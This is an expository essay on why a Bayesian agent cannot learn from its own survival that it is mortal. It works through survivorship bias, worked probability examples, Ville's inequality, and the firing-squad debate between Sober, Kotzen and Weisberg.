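# Why a Bayesian agent cannot learn from its own experience that it is mortal

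## What it would take to learn about one's own death

A Bayesian agent assigns probabilities to rival hypotheses about the world and revises them by a fixed rule as it makes observations. Given enough time, it can learn whether a coin is biased or how often it rains. It cannot learn in the same way that it is mortal, because it can observe things only while it is alive and so never observes its own death, the one event that would settle the question. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) write in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* that the only event that could raise such an agent's belief in a deadly environment, relative to an otherwise identical safe one, is "the agent's own death, from which the agent can never learn".

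People know that they will die from funerals, from biology, and from the fact that nobody lives to two hundred. None of these is an experience of one's own death. An agent without such sources, such as the only one of its kind with no others to observe, would have only its own record of being alive. The argument concerns what the agent can and cannot learn from that record.

### Odds and the risk of death

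Call the hypothesis that the agent can die D, and a rival on which it cannot die S. The agent's prior is the probability it gives each hypothesis before it takes its observations into account, and its posterior is the probability it gives each afterwards. The likelihood is the probability that a hypothesis gives to the observations the agent in fact made. For two hypotheses and some evidence E, Bayes' rule then takes a compact form:

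P(D given E) / P(S given E) = P(D) / P(S) × P(E given D) / P(E given S)

The posterior odds equal the prior odds multiplied by the ratio of the likelihoods. If E was twice as probable under D as under S, the odds of D double. If E was equally probable under both, the odds don't change, however improbable E was. So a survivor whose escape was a million to one under both hypotheses can't use it as evidence for either one over the other.

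This report uses the definition of death from Martin and colleagues, in which an agent and its environment take turns. The agent acts, the environment returns an observation (with a reward attached), and the agent chooses its next action based on everything so far. The agent dies at a given step if no observation comes back. The exchange then stops because the agent has nothing to respond to. The death risk, or hazard, is the probability that the agent dies in the next time step, given that it is alive now. This risk can vary, so a single hypothesis can assign a high death risk to standing at a cliff edge and almost none to sitting in an armchair.

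On this definition, pain, dizziness and the sight of the ground approaching fast are all observations made during life, though an agent may have excellent reasons to take them as bad signs. But the agent would see the ground approach in the same way in a world where something always catches falling agents at the last moment. It therefore cannot tell from what it sees on the way down whether it is in that world or in one where the fall will kill it.

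That second world is a safe counterpart of the first, meaning a hypothesis that gives death zero probability but makes the same predictions at each step as the deadly hypothesis does, given that the agent survives. Under a deadly hypothesis, the probabilities of the possible next observations add up to less than one, because the remainder is the probability of death. The safe counterpart scales these probabilities up proportionally at every step so that they add up to one. For example, if the deadly hypothesis gives 45% to a red light, 45% to a green light and 10% to death, its safe counterpart gives 50% to each light.

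The safe counterpart is contrived in most practical settings, but it isolates the question of mortality because it differs from the deadly hypothesis only in whether the agent can die. An arbitrary safe hypothesis would usually differ in other predictions too, such as the colour of the lights or the frequency of earthquakes, so evidence about earthquakes would be counted as evidence about mortality.

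### A filter on the data

Survivorship bias is the mistake of studying only what lasted. Teruji Thomas (2024) gives an example in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*. David seeks out ten centenarians who follow a Mediterranean diet and notes that none of them has had a fatal heart attack in a hundred years. He has learned almost nothing about the diet, because he looked only for people aged a hundred and would presumably have found ten of them even if the diet were quite unhealthy.

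Thomas then supposes that David had instead picked his ten people at random when they were young, and that all of them happened to reach a hundred. Their survival is now good evidence for the diet, even if the people, their meals and their hearts are exactly the same as before. David's original method of recruitment guaranteed that he would find survivors, whereas people picked when young could have died before reaching a hundred. Much of the disagreement about mortality and evidence is over which of these two groups a surviving agent resembles.

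David stands outside his sample, so if he suspects a bias he can look for the dead. *A Primer on the Anthropic Principle*, the introduction to Nick Bostrom's book *Anthropic Bias* (2002), separates ordinary selection effects, which come from the limits of an instrument or a survey, from observation selection effects, which arise because someone must be in a position to observe the data. It gives an old story retold by Francis Bacon as an example of the ordinary kind. A man in a temple is shown a picture of people who made vows to the gods and escaped shipwreck, and he asks where the ones are who made their vows and drowned. The drowned left no portraits, but somebody on shore could have noticed that they were missing, whereas a dead agent cannot notice its own absence.

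### The argument

With these pieces in place the argument is short.

1. An agent receives data only while it is alive.
2. Every observation that a living agent can make is at least as probable under the safe counterpart as under the deadly hypothesis, because the counterpart scales those probabilities up or leaves them alone.
3. Death is the one event for which the order is reversed. The deadly hypothesis gives it some probability and the safe counterpart gives it none, so it is the only single event that directly favours "I can die" over "I cannot".
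4. By step 1, no datum that the agent ever holds is that event.
5. So no datum that the agent ever holds directly favours its being mortal over the safe counterpart.

Step 1 follows from the definition of death, and anyone who expects to go on observing afterwards is talking about a different event. Step 2 is the substantive step, and it depends on which rival hypothesis is chosen. An observation can favour a deadly hypothesis over some other safe hypothesis, such as one that predicts different lights or fewer earthquakes.

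An agent can still believe that it is mortal. If its prior gives the safe counterpart of the deadly hypothesis zero probability, it will always rule that counterpart out. If its prior odds are a thousand to one for mortality, it can have a very sound view of its mortality. But if it starts out undecided between the two hypotheses, its own continuing experience cannot lead it to favor the deadly one.

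Before a Bayesian agent sees the evidence, the confidence it expects to have afterward, averaged over every possible outcome, must equal its current confidence. If surviving a danger makes the agent slightly less confident that the danger can kill it, then dying must raise that confidence, and it does so to certainty. A bystander can learn from either outcome, but the agent can learn only from survival, which lowers its confidence.

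### Two conclusions that are easy to confuse

So far the argument shows what survival cannot do. It leaves open what survival does do, and two answers are in circulation.

If survival counts as evidence, the agent treats "I am still here" like any other observation. The safe hypothesis gives survival a probability of one at each step, while its deadly counterpart gives it one minus the death risk. The likelihood ratio for a step the agent survives is therefore one minus the death risk, whatever else the agent observes. The odds of the deadly hypothesis fall a little if there was a risk and stay the same if there was none, so they can never exceed the prior odds. Martin and colleagues prove a result of this kind for a broad class of Bayesian agents. They point out that the more danger such an agent survives, the surer it becomes that there was none, even when the environment really does put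 it at risk of death at every step.

The agent may reason that, since only a living agent can ask whether it is mortal, it should judge every hypothesis on the condition that it survived. It then replaces the ordinary likelihood with the survival-conditioned likelihood, which is the probability a hypothesis gives to the observations, given that the agent survived to make them. If the agent conditions on survival one step at a time, a deadly hypothesis and its safe counterpart assign the same likelihoods, because the recipe constructs the counterpart to match in this way. The likelihood ratio is therefore one at every step, and the odds between the two hypotheses never change.

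The step-by-step proviso matters when the death risk at one step depends on what the agent saw at an earlier step. Conditioning all at once on having survived the whole stretch is then a different calculation, and the particular history can shift the odds, though the bare fact of survival still cannot.

Both conclusions leave the agent's belief "tied to the prior", which may be why writers confuse them, but the phrase means something different in each case. When survival counts as evidence, the agent's odds of being mortal can't rise above the prior odds, and after a long and dangerous past they may be far below them. When the agent conditions on survival, its odds stay at the prior. Suppose two agents start at even odds and each live through a thousand real dangers. The agent that counts survival as evidence has all but dismissed the idea that it can die. The agent that conditions on survival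 is still at even odds and regards its record as uninformative. Neither has learned that it is mortal, but they would give very different advice about the next danger.

Other respected researchers have also given the second answer. In *Observer selection effects*, Anders Sandberg points out that every living human has an unbroken line of ancestors who survived at least five mass extinctions. He warns against expecting the same luck in future, because he thinks past success is no evidence for it. Thomas finds similar reasoning in a 2005 note on natural catastrophes by Max Tegmark and Bostrom, who argue that observers are bound to find that their own planet was lucky, however often planets are sterilised.

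Thomas disagrees. He argues that what an agent ought to believe depends on the evidence it has, and that it doesn't matter in itself whether the agent could easily have had different evidence. The phrase *bound to find* is also ambiguous. It may be a law of nature that observers have long safe histories behind them, but they had to discover that they had one, and the discovery can bear on how dangerous the world is. *Firing squads and fine-tuning* (2005) makes a related complaint against the philosopher Elliott Sober, who held that a selection effect undermines the argument from the apparent fine-tuning of the universe to a designer. The paper traces Sober's view to a confusion about what an agent should treat as background when it evaluates likelihoods. The two conclusions differ because one treats "I survived" as background and the other treats it as evidence.

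An agent that fixed its prior before it ran the risk is like the people in the cohort David recruited young. Its survival was an open question when it set its odds, and it has since learned the answer, so the case for counting its survival as evidence seems strong. The case is less clear when those asking the question exist only because the answer was survival. Nobody was around four billion years ago to set a prior for the survival of life on Earth. Thomas thinks this makes no difference. He imagines an observer on Mars, whose existence never depended on the Earth's luck. The Martian and an Earthling can know the same history of the Earth and differ only in which of the two each of them is. Thomas holds that "I am the Earthling" and "I am the Martian" are equally likely whatever the true rate of catastrophes, so the two should arrive at the same estimate of that rate. He allows that a subjective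 Bayesian might weigh those two possibilities differently, but he thinks reason requires treating them as equal. That requirement is a philosophical commitment that does not follow from the algebra.

### Direct and indirect evidence

Both conclusions concern only direct evidence, which is the evidence an agent's own survival provides about its risk of death when the rival hypotheses make the same predictions about everything else. The agent can also get plenty of indirect evidence. Sandberg notes that the Earth's crater record may understate the rate of very severe impacts, since a severe enough impact would have prevented observers from existing, whereas the Moon's record does not have this bias. An agent can study the Moon, other agents, or the accidents that nearly killed it, and infer how often deadly events happen.

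The agent must then still apply the rate to itself. There is always a safe counterpart hypothesis, in which everything is as dangerous as it looks except to the agent. No observation of craters or other people's deaths can refute this hypothesis. If the agent rejects it, that is because its prior gave very little weight to being the exception.

The following cases test these points to different degrees. The first three are an agent with an unknown but constant risk of death, a prisoner whom a firing squad misses, and AIXI (an idealised learning agent) in an environment that can kill it. The next are eruption rates estimated from the record of a planet that survived, bounds on the risks of human extinction and vacuum decay (a hypothetical physical catastrophe that would spread at the speed of light), and quantum suicide and the inference to immortality. The last is an agent that sees others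 die and survives its own accidents.

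## An agent with an unknown but constant risk of death

Suppose an agent can observe only that it is still alive. At each step it either makes that observation or dies. Its risk of death is the same at every step, but it doesn't know what the risk is. Its prior gives probability one half to a deadly hypothesis D, with a death risk of 0.1 per step, and one half to a safe hypothesis S, with a death risk of zero. S is the safe counterpart of D because there is only one thing to observe. The calculations in this section are this report's own except where a source is named.

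Under D the probability of surviving n steps is 0.9^n, and under S it is one. If the agent counts its survival as evidence, Bayes' rule gives

P(D given n survived steps) = 0.9^n / (1 + 0.9^n)

Under D, the probability of surviving 20 steps is 0.9^20, or about 0.122, so the posterior probability of D after 20 steps is about 10.8%. If the agent instead takes its survival as given, both likelihoods become one and the posterior stays at 50%.

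| Steps survived | Belief in D, counting survival | Estimated death risk at the next step | Belief in D, conditioning on survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 5% | 50% |
| 1 | 47.4% | 4.7% | 50% |
| 5 | 37.1% | 3.7% | 50% |
| 10 | 25.9% | 2.6% | 50% |
| 20 | 10.8% | 1.1% | 50% |
| 50 | 0.5% | 0.05% | 50% |

The estimated risk in the third column is the counting agent's belief in D multiplied by 0.1. The actual risk doesn't change, so if D is true, step 21 is as dangerous as step 1. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting* (2022) notes in its review of survival analysis that only a constant hazard is memoryless. Under such a hazard, an agent that has lasted a long time has the same chance of lasting another hour as one that has just started.

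So the agent can learn from its survival only if it was unsure of its risk to begin with. The essay *Datasets that change the odds you exist* illustrates this with a dinner guest who has to play a game with a revolver, survives, and is then offered another bet. In one version, his survival shows that his revolver is empty, so he can accept the bet and be sure of gaining $40. In the other, he knows that every revolver has bullets in half of its chambers, so he learns nothing new from surviving and should turn down even odds of winning $40 or losing $60.

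### A prior over every possible risk

Two hypotheses are very few. Suppose the agent thinks that its death risk could be anything between zero and one, with every value equally likely. After n survived steps it has multiplied the weight of each possible risk h by (1 − h)^n, and the average of h under the new weights is

estimated death risk = 1 / (n + 2)

This is Laplace's rule of succession applied to a record with no deaths. The estimated risk of death at the next step starts at one half and falls to 1/22, or about 4.5%, after 20 steps and to about 0.1% after a thousand. An agent that conditions on survival keeps its estimate at one half however many steps it survives.

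The counting agent with this prior never concludes that it is immortal, because a uniform prior assigns zero probability to any single value of the risk, including zero. After n steps, its probability of surviving m more is (n + 1)/(n + m + 1). At step 20, it gives itself even odds of surviving another 21 steps. It is still as certain as it was before the first step that it will die eventually, and surviving has only led it to believe that death is further off.

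*Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (Fedus, Gelada and colleagues, 2019) uses an agent of this kind to model impatience. It builds on a 1998 result by Sozou, in which a future reward is worth less because the agent may not live to collect it. The chance of surviving to time t falls exponentially if the hazard is constant and known, but if the hazard is unknown and its prior is exponential with mean k, the chance is 1/(1 + kt), which falls much more slowly when t is large. An agent that reaches a distant date probably had a low hazard all along, and its estimate of the hazard at that date would be k/(1 + kt) instead of k.

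Fedus and colleagues illustrate this with a stranger who offers $1 million now or $1.1 million tomorrow. Many people would take the million. If the choice is between $1 million in 365 days and $1.1 million in 366, many would wait the extra day, since a promise that has held for a year will probably hold for one more day.

### The lowest risk the prior allows

Now suppose the agent considers only two possible risks of death per step, 0.01 and 0.1, and initially thinks them equally likely. Each step it survives multiplies the odds of the higher risk against the lower by 0.9/0.99, or 10/11. After 20 steps, the agent assigns the higher risk a probability of about 12.9% and estimates its chance of dying at the next step at about 2.2%. After 100 steps, that estimate is within a thousandth of a percentage point of 1%.

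The estimate stops at 1%, so even an immortal agent with this prior would go on believing that each step carries that risk. After a thousand steps, it would have to regard its survival as luck with a probability of about one in 23,000, because no hypothesis in its prior explains that survival better.

The same thing happens with any prior over constant risks. Each step survived is more likely under a lower risk than a higher one, so the agent's belief converges on the lowest risk its prior allows. The true risk does not affect that limit, because all living agents of the same age have the same record of survival at every step. The true risk affects only how many agents survive to that age. The agent ends up sure that it is safe if the lowest risk in its prior is zero, and sure that it is mortal if the lowest is 1%.

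This also limits how much a richer set of hypotheses can help. For example, adding a hypothesis with a death risk of one in a thousand greatly slows the drift towards S but does not stop it. The odds of the new hypothesis against S still fall by a factor of ten for about every 2,300 steps the agent survives.

### Calibration

The counting agent's belief that it is mortal is well calibrated among survivors. Suppose we build 1,000 mortal agents with a death risk of 0.1 per step and 1,000 immortal ones, and give them all the even prior over D and S. After 20 steps, all the immortals and an average of 121.6 mortals are still running. About 10.8% of the survivors are therefore mortal, which matches the probability each survivor gives to being mortal.

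These agents are well calibrated in the statistical sense, meaning that among those that assign a given probability to a claim, the claim is true about that often. Survivors that had stayed at 50% would accept an even-money bet that they were mortal, and they would lose it about nine times in ten.

The agents are calibrated because the builder's mix of mortal and immortal agents matched their prior. If the builder had made 2,000 mortal agents and no immortal ones, about 243 would be alive after 20 steps. Each would still assign D a probability of 10.8%. All of them would be badly wrong, and none could discover the error from its own experience.

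### The belief that nobody holds

Every agent still alive after 20 steps has lowered its probability of being mortal from 50% to 10.8%. The average posterior should still equal the prior, but it does only if the average includes the agents that died.

Before it starts, the agent has a 56.1% chance of being alive after 20 steps (certain survival under S, 12.2% under D, each weighted by a half). In that case its belief in D will be 10.8%. In the other 43.9% of cases it will be dead, D will be true, and the correct posterior for D will be 100%:

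0.561 × 0.108 + 0.439 × 1 = 0.50

The second term is much larger, and it stands for a belief that no agent has. The average over only the beliefs that agents hold after 20 steps is 10.8%.

*Bayesian Inference Does Not Lead You Astray... On Average* proves that if a hypothesis is true, its expected posterior is never below its prior. This theorem is misleading here for the same reason. A mortal agent that starts out 50% confident that it is mortal has a 12.2% chance of surviving with a posterior of 10.8%, and an 87.8% chance of dying, in which case the posterior is 100%. The expected posterior is about 89%, but all of the increase comes from the case in which the agent is dead. If the agent survives and can use its belief, it is always less confident than it was at the start that it is mortal.

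### How often a mortal agent is misled

The odds of D against S fall by a factor of 1/0.9^n over n survived steps. A mortal agent's chance of surviving those steps is 0.9^n, so its chance of living to see this misleading record falls by the same factor. For the odds to fall by a factor of at least k, the agent must survive until 0.9^n is at most 1/k, and its chance of doing so is about 1/k.

A mortal agent must survive 22 steps before the odds it assigns to being mortal fall tenfold, and it has a 9.8% chance of surviving that long. A hundredfold fall takes 44 steps, which it has a 0.97% chance of surviving. A thousandfold fall takes 66 steps, and its chance of surviving those is just under one in a thousand.

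This is a case of Ville's inequality, which Jean Ville proved in 1939. *Test Martingales, Bayes Factors and p-Values* (Shafer, Shen and colleagues, 2009) explains it through a gambler who starts with one dollar and bets against a hypothesis at the odds it implies. If the hypothesis is true, the bets are fair, and the chance that the gambler's capital ever reaches k dollars is at most 1/k. In the words of *Real-time Program Evaluation using Anytime-valid Rank Tests* (2025), the odds of *ever* doubling one's money in a sequence of fair bets are no better than 50/50.

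Our agent corresponds to a gambler who bets everything on survival at each step. Under D, a fair bet multiplies the stake by 1/0.9 if the agent lives and pays nothing if it dies. A starting dollar grows to $2.09 after seven survived steps, and a mortal agent has a 47.8% chance of getting that far. The chance is slightly below one half because the capital jumps past $2 instead of landing on it, which *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022) calls overshoot. The same paper warns against strategies that can lose everything, because a gambler with no capital can't register any later evidence. That concern doesn't apply to our agent, which loses its capital only when it dies and gets no evidence after that.

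*Anytime-Valid Inference for Multinomial Count Data* (2020) gives a short proof that the odds against a true hypothesis stay constant in expectation. The proof sums over every possible outcome, which here means survival, with probability 0.9, and death, with probability 0.1. Survival raises the odds against D, and death reduces them to zero. If we leave out death, the odds against D rise at every step.

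The bound holds no matter when anyone looks at the data. *A Bayes Factor Framework for Unified Parameter Estimation and Hypothesis Testing* (2024) notes that this is true even if an experimenter watches continuously and stops as soon as the evidence favors a false hypothesis over the true one. This is reassuring, but for three reasons it is less reassuring for a mortal agent than for a scientist testing a coin.

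It counts all the mortal agents that started, including those that died. The odds have fallen tenfold for every mortal agent still alive at step 22.

A scientist who has been misled by a run of heads can also expect later tosses to correct the error. As Shafer and colleagues point out, a gambler's capital may fall again, making the hypothesis look better. But the agent's odds can't recover while it lives, because every further step moves them in the same direction.

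The bound also requires the agent's true risk to be among its hypotheses. Suppose the agent considers only two death risks per step, 0.1 and zero, when its true risk is 0.001. It then has a 97.8% chance of reaching step 22, when its odds of being immortal, relative to D, will have grown tenfold. Its chance of surviving long enough for those odds to grow a thousandfold is still about 94%. An agent with a small risk that it never considered will almost always be misled for a while before it dies.

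### Whether the survivor has made a mistake

Each of the 122 mortal agents still alive after 20 steps gives D a probability of 10.8%, although D is true for that agent. It is hard to say what such an agent should have done differently, because its record is identical to those of the thousand immortal agents. Any rule that made it more cautious would make them more cautious too, and would be wrong far more often than right.

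*Learning Russian Roulette*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, disputes this conclusion. A player gets a dollar each time he spins the barrel of a six-chamber revolver with one bullet in it and pulls the trigger, and he has survived a great many rounds. Each round he survives multiplies the odds that he in particular can't lose by 6/5, so after enough rounds a Bayesian will keep playing. The post argues that he should stop, and that a theory that tells him to continue is flawed. In the comments, the author adds that, on this theory, a rational agent that survives long enough will eventually kill itself unless it literally can't.

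One commenter replies by imagining, in round numbers, a million players, of whom a thousand are unkillable, each playing 76 rounds or until dead. About a thousand unkillable players and one lucky mortal will be left, and the commenter doesn't think these survivors are wrong to believe that they are probably immortal. Another commenter compares the lucky mortal to a poker player who was right to bet heavily on four of a kind, even though he lost a lot of money to a royal flush.

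The author replies that he isn't sure these unkillable people exist. That is a fair objection to the head count, which is persuasive only if the prior describes a real population, but it applies to the prior and not to the update. A participant in the discussion of *Anthropically Blind*, another LessWrong post, makes the same distinction, saying that a correct reasoner makes ordinary Bayesian updates but avoids priors that postulate "anthropic angels", unseen protectors who intervene to keep the observer alive.

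The trouble such a prior can cause depends on its size. One commenter on the roulette post gives immunity a prior probability of 10^-15. The player would have to survive about 190 rounds before he thought immunity as likely as an ordinary one-in-six risk, and an ordinary player's chance of surviving that long is also about 10^-15. The player should suspect long before then that the gun was empty, a possibility the commenter gives one chance in a thousand and the player could check by firing at a wall.

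I would not say the survivor made a mistake. It reasoned correctly, but its luck in surviving misled it.

### Choosing between a risky and a safe action

Suppose the agent can now choose at each step between a safe action, which never kills it, and a risky one, which carries the unknown risk. Surviving a safe action does not change its beliefs about that risk, so those beliefs depend on how many risky actions it has taken, not on its age. Martin and colleagues note that their agent, too, becomes sure of its immortality only by taking risky actions and surviving.

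Suppose the risky action gives a reward of 1 if the agent survives and −50 if it dies, while the safe action gives 0. Taking the risky action once is worthwhile if the estimated risk of death is below 1/51, or about 2%. An agent with the even prior estimates the risk at 5% and declines. If something first forces it to take 14 risky steps and it survives them, its estimate drops to about 1.9% and it accepts.

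That policy does well across the population. Of the original 2,000 agents, the 1,000 immortals and about 229 mortals survive 14 risky steps. If they all accept one more, the immortals gain a total of 1,000 and the mortals lose an expected total of about 940, for a net gain of about 60. It is still a very bad bet for each mortal agent. An agent that conditions on survival keeps estimating the risk at 5% and declines every time, which protects the mortals but means the immortals gain nothing.

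Planning ahead can change the agent's choice. Experimenting is usually worthwhile because bad results let the experimenter stop in time, but here the only bad result is death. The agent therefore can't plan to stop if the risk turns out to be high, and can only choose how many risky steps to take. With the payoffs above, plans of 41 or more steps gain on average, and shorter plans lose. An agent that can take that many steps should start at once, even though it would decline if offered only one. If it is mortal, the plan will almost certainly kill it.

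This result depends heavily on the lump of probability that the prior places on zero risk. A commenter on *Learning Russian Roulette* claims that a player with a uniform prior over the risk and logarithmic utility (each extra dollar matters less as his total grows) will never play if he minds dying enough. The algebra confirms this. With a starting balance of w dollars, a plan to play m rounds gives him a 1/(m + 1) chance of gaining log(1 + m/w) and an m/(m + 1) chance of dying. No value of m makes the plan worthwhile if dying lowers his utility by more than 1/w, which for a player with $100 is about as much as losing one dollar would.

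## The firing squad that misses

In a thought experiment the philosopher John Leslie introduced in 1989, a prisoner faces a firing squad and every marksman misses. The marksmen may have had orders to spare him, or they may all have tried to kill him and failed. Philosophers have argued since about whether the prisoner may count his own survival as evidence. The case replaces the long run of small risks in the previous section with a single enormous one.

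Let D be the hypothesis that the squad aimed to kill and S the hypothesis that it meant to miss. Suppose that before the shots the prisoner gives S a probability of 1%. A squad that means to miss always does, and a squad that aims to kill misses one time in a million. If survival counts as evidence, Bayes' rule gives

P(S given survival) = 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.000001) ≈ 99.99%

The odds were 99 to 1 against S and are now about 10,000 to 1 in its favour. If the prisoner instead takes his survival as given, it has probability one under both hypotheses, and the probability of S stays at 1%.

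Suppose the same squad, with the same intentions, will fire again in the morning. A prisoner who counts his survival as evidence about those intentions puts his risk of death at about one in 10,000 and might see little need to escape, while one who conditions on his survival puts the risk at 99% and should try almost any means of escape tonight.

The prisoner can count his survival as evidence without believing in miracles. It favours the idea that bullets can't hurt him exactly as strongly as it favours S, but he began with far more reason to believe S, the ordinary explanation. For the same reason, the roulette player should suspect an empty gun long before he suspects that he is immune.

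### Sober's argument

Sober was mainly interested in the constants of physics. If some of them had been slightly different, life could not have existed, and some theists infer that a designer chose them. One objection is that nobody could have observed constants that rule out observers, so observing constants that permit life is not evidence of a designer. Leslie's prisoner is a problem for this objection because he could not have observed his own death either, yet his inference looks sound. Sober defended the objection and applied it to the prisoner, who on this view must condition on his survival.

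The argument is modelled on a fishing net that the astronomer Arthur Eddington described in 1939. *Selection Biases in Likelihood Arguments* (Kotzen 2012) uses a version in which an angler wonders whether large fish make up 90% of the fish in a pond or only 10%. Her net always brings up exactly one fish. She catches a large one, which seems to favour the 90% hypothesis by nine to one. Then she notices that the holes in her net are too big to hold a small fish. She was certain to catch a large fish whichever hypothesis was true, so her catch favours neither.

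Her mistake was to leave out something she knew. She broke what philosophers call the requirement of total evidence, the rule that we should reason from the strongest statement of our evidence. Kotzen illustrates it with a snake slithering towards him. If he knew nothing more, he would have a reason to fear death, but he knows it is a corn snake, and corn snakes don't hurt people.

Sober's argument about the prisoner then runs as follows.

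1. The likelihoods must take account of how the evidence was obtained.
2. The prisoner could obtain evidence after the volley only if he was alive to do so.
3. He should therefore assume, under both hypotheses, that he is alive after the volley.
4. On that assumption he is certain to find himself alive, whatever the squad intended.
5. The likelihoods are equal, so finding himself alive does not favour S.

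Like Sober, Bostrom (2000) starts from a fishing net in *Observational Selection Effects and Probability*. He argues that an observer's own existence imposes a filter no different in principle from the net's.

### How much to assume

The third step is the weak one. It is right to account for how the evidence arrived, but the argument does this by treating a fact as background knowledge instead of evidence, and it needs a rule for which facts to treat this way.

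Kotzen calls this the line-drawing problem. The angler should include the size of the net's holes in her background assumptions. But it is also a fact about her method that it produced a large fish this time. If she assumes that too, the catch becomes certain under every hypothesis, even with a net fine enough to hold minnows, and no observation could be evidence for anything. Sober wants to include all information about the observation process. Kotzen presumes that he would leave out the result itself, but doesn't know on what grounds.

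According to Kotzen, Jonathan Weisberg instead holds that the background should contain only conditional facts about what the observer could not have observed. The prisoner's background would include a fact such as "if the bullets kill me, I will not observe it", which is true whether the squad was murderous or merciful and leaves open whether he lives. Given only this background, the probability that he will find himself alive is one under S and one in a million under D, so his survival keeps its full weight as evidence for S. *Firing squads and fine-tuning*, Weisberg's reply to Sober, accordingly denies that firing squad cases involve any observation selection effect.

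Kotzen thinks the search for the right line is itself a mistake. He proposes to treat the facts about the process as one more piece of evidence. If E is what the observer finds and I is the information about how he came to find it, then under any hypothesis H

P(E and I given H) = P(E given H and I) × P(I given H)

In the prisoner's case, E is "I observe that I am alive" and I is "I am around to make observations". The first factor on the right is 1 under both hypotheses, as Sober says. The second is 1 under S and one in a million under D. Sober's rule compares only the first factors, so it leaves out the millionfold difference between the second factors.

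The second factor makes no difference in the case of Eddington's net, because the angler was equally likely to pick up a coarse net beside either pond. Kotzen's rule and Sober's therefore give the same answer about the fish, which may explain why Sober's rule looked right. The rules differ only when the process of observation was more likely under one hypothesis than under the other.

A defender of Sober might reply that I is then the real evidence and E adds nothing to it. Kotzen, who discussed this worry with Sober, agrees that E adds nothing once I is known. But he thinks the interesting question is how confident the prisoner should be after learning both, regardless of which one provides the support. That seems right, since the prisoner's decision about tonight's escape depends only on the combined effect of E and I.

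### Why the net has holes

Kotzen makes the same point with a fishing example. The angler's research assistant knows what is in the pond and wants her to catch a fish of the more common kind. He brings the coarse net if most of the fish are large and the fine net if most are small, and she knows all this. When he hands her the coarse net, she can conclude that most of the fish are large before using it. Catching a large fish then gives her no further evidence of this.

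Thomas reaches the same result with a different story. His angler, Sarah, has a net with six-inch holes and catches only fish longer than that. In the ordinary version, she learns little or nothing about smaller fish. In the second version, she knows that somebody designed the net to catch every fish in the pond. The size of the holes is now evidence that the pond has no small fish, because if it had any, the designer would have made the holes smaller.

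Sarah could not have caught a small fish in either version, so if that impossibility made her catch uninformative, it would do so in both. The two versions differ in whether the holes are related to the fish.

Thomas also notes that the ordinary version works only because Sarah knows how big the holes are. If she didn't, catching only large fish would be some evidence that there were no small ones.

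The prisoner knows about his filter and knows that it depends on the squad. Whether the marksmen hit him determines whether he can observe anything after the volley, and is very closely connected to whether they tried to hit him. His case is therefore much more like the designed net than the ordinary one.

### The bystander

Suppose a bystander watches the execution. She also gave S a probability of 1%, and she sees the prisoner still standing after the shots. Nobody disputes that she can now be 99.99% sure that the squad meant to miss, since she would have seen the outcome even if the prisoner had died.

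If Sober is right about the prisoner, then he and a bystander who started with the same opinion and watched the same volley should now hold opposite opinions about whether the squad meant to kill him. They can discuss it, but neither has any information the other lacks. The prisoner would have to tell her that she is right to think the squad spared him, and that he would think so too in her place, but that he still thinks it did its best to kill him.

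Kotzen counts this difference between the first person and the third as a drawback of Sober's rule, though it isn't a contradiction. People can rationally draw different conclusions from the same fact if it reached them in different ways, as with the centenarians whom David sought out and those he recruited young. But anyone who learned how David had found his sample would discount it to the same degree. In the firing squad case, the prisoner and the bystander each know exactly how the other got the evidence, and on Sober's view they should still disagree.

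### Evidence that one could not have failed to have

The argument relies on the principle that evidence I could not have failed to have is no evidence. This principle sounds almost like common sense, but it can mean two things.

It may mean that an observation is worthless as evidence if I was bound to make it whichever hypothesis was true. This follows from Bayes' rule, because such an observation has a likelihood of one under every hypothesis. But it doesn't apply to the prisoner, because if the squad had aimed to kill, he would almost certainly not have lived to observe that they missed.

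It may instead mean that an observation is not evidence if I could not have made the contrary one. This applies to the prisoner, who could never have observed that he was dead. But it is false, as an example in which the observer is in no danger shows. Suppose the bystander takes a sleeping pill before the volley and arranges for a guard to wake her that afternoon only if the prisoner lives. If the guard wakes her, it would be absurd for her to leave her probability at 1%, even though she could not have woken that afternoon to hear that he had died.

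If the squad had hit the prisoner, she would still have woken the next day and learned of his death, while he would have learned nothing. This difference does not affect what she should conclude from waking up this afternoon, or what he should conclude from still being alive.

The two readings are indistinguishable in Eddington's example only because the net never comes up empty. Suppose instead that each throw encloses one fish at random, and that small fish slip out through the holes. The angler then has a 90% chance of landing a fish if most are large and a 10% chance if most are small. Landing a large fish again favours the first hypothesis by nine to one, even though she could not have landed a small one. A dead prisoner corresponds to an empty net, but the angler, unlike the prisoner, can observe that outcome and learn from it.

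### What Sober conceded

Sober held that the prisoner's likelihoods are equal, but he allowed that the prisoner can use other information, such as records of past executions, to interpret his survival without comparing likelihoods. If a hundred million prisoners had faced squads like this one, about a million would have been spared on purpose and about 99 would have survived a sincere attempt to kill them. A prisoner who knew this, and had no reason to think himself an unusual survivor, could conclude that he was almost certainly spared on purpose. The probability is again 99.99%, so a well-informed prisoner can still infer nearly everything that the equal-likelihoods argument seemed to rule out.

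The fine-tuning argument rests on the assumption that the constants of physics keep the same values for as long as the universe lasts. In his later work Sober allowed that if they could change from one moment to the next between values that permit life and values that don't, then finding that they permit life would arguably favour design over chance. The prisoner is rather like an observer in such a universe, because he was alive before the shots and could easily have been dead after them.

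Sober did not extend this allowance to the constants as physicists understand them. *The Design Argument* (Sober 2018) returns to the fine-tuning argument, and according to a reader's account in the forum discussion *Does probability refute evolution?*, he still thinks that the selection effect defeats it. So one can agree that the prisoner learns from his survival and deny that observers learn anything from a universe that permits them. Anyone who holds both views needs a relevant difference between the two cases, and the obvious candidate is that the prisoner existed before the squad fired.

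### A prior held before the danger

The prisoner has a reason, beyond intuition, to count his survival as evidence. Before the squad fires, he can work out how confident he should be in S if he lives, and the answer is 99.99%. If he lives and then settles on 1%, he departs from his earlier judgement even though nothing has happened that he hadn't allowed for.

A bookmaker could exploit him. Before the volley, she sells him a ticket for $99 that pays $100 if the squad meant to miss and nothing if it aimed to kill and failed. If he dies, she refunds the $99 to his family. By his own figures, the ticket is worth slightly more than $99. If he survives and conditions on his survival, he then values the ticket at $1 and sells it back to her for $2. He loses $97 if he lives and nothing if he dies, and the bookmaker doesn't need to know anything about the squad.

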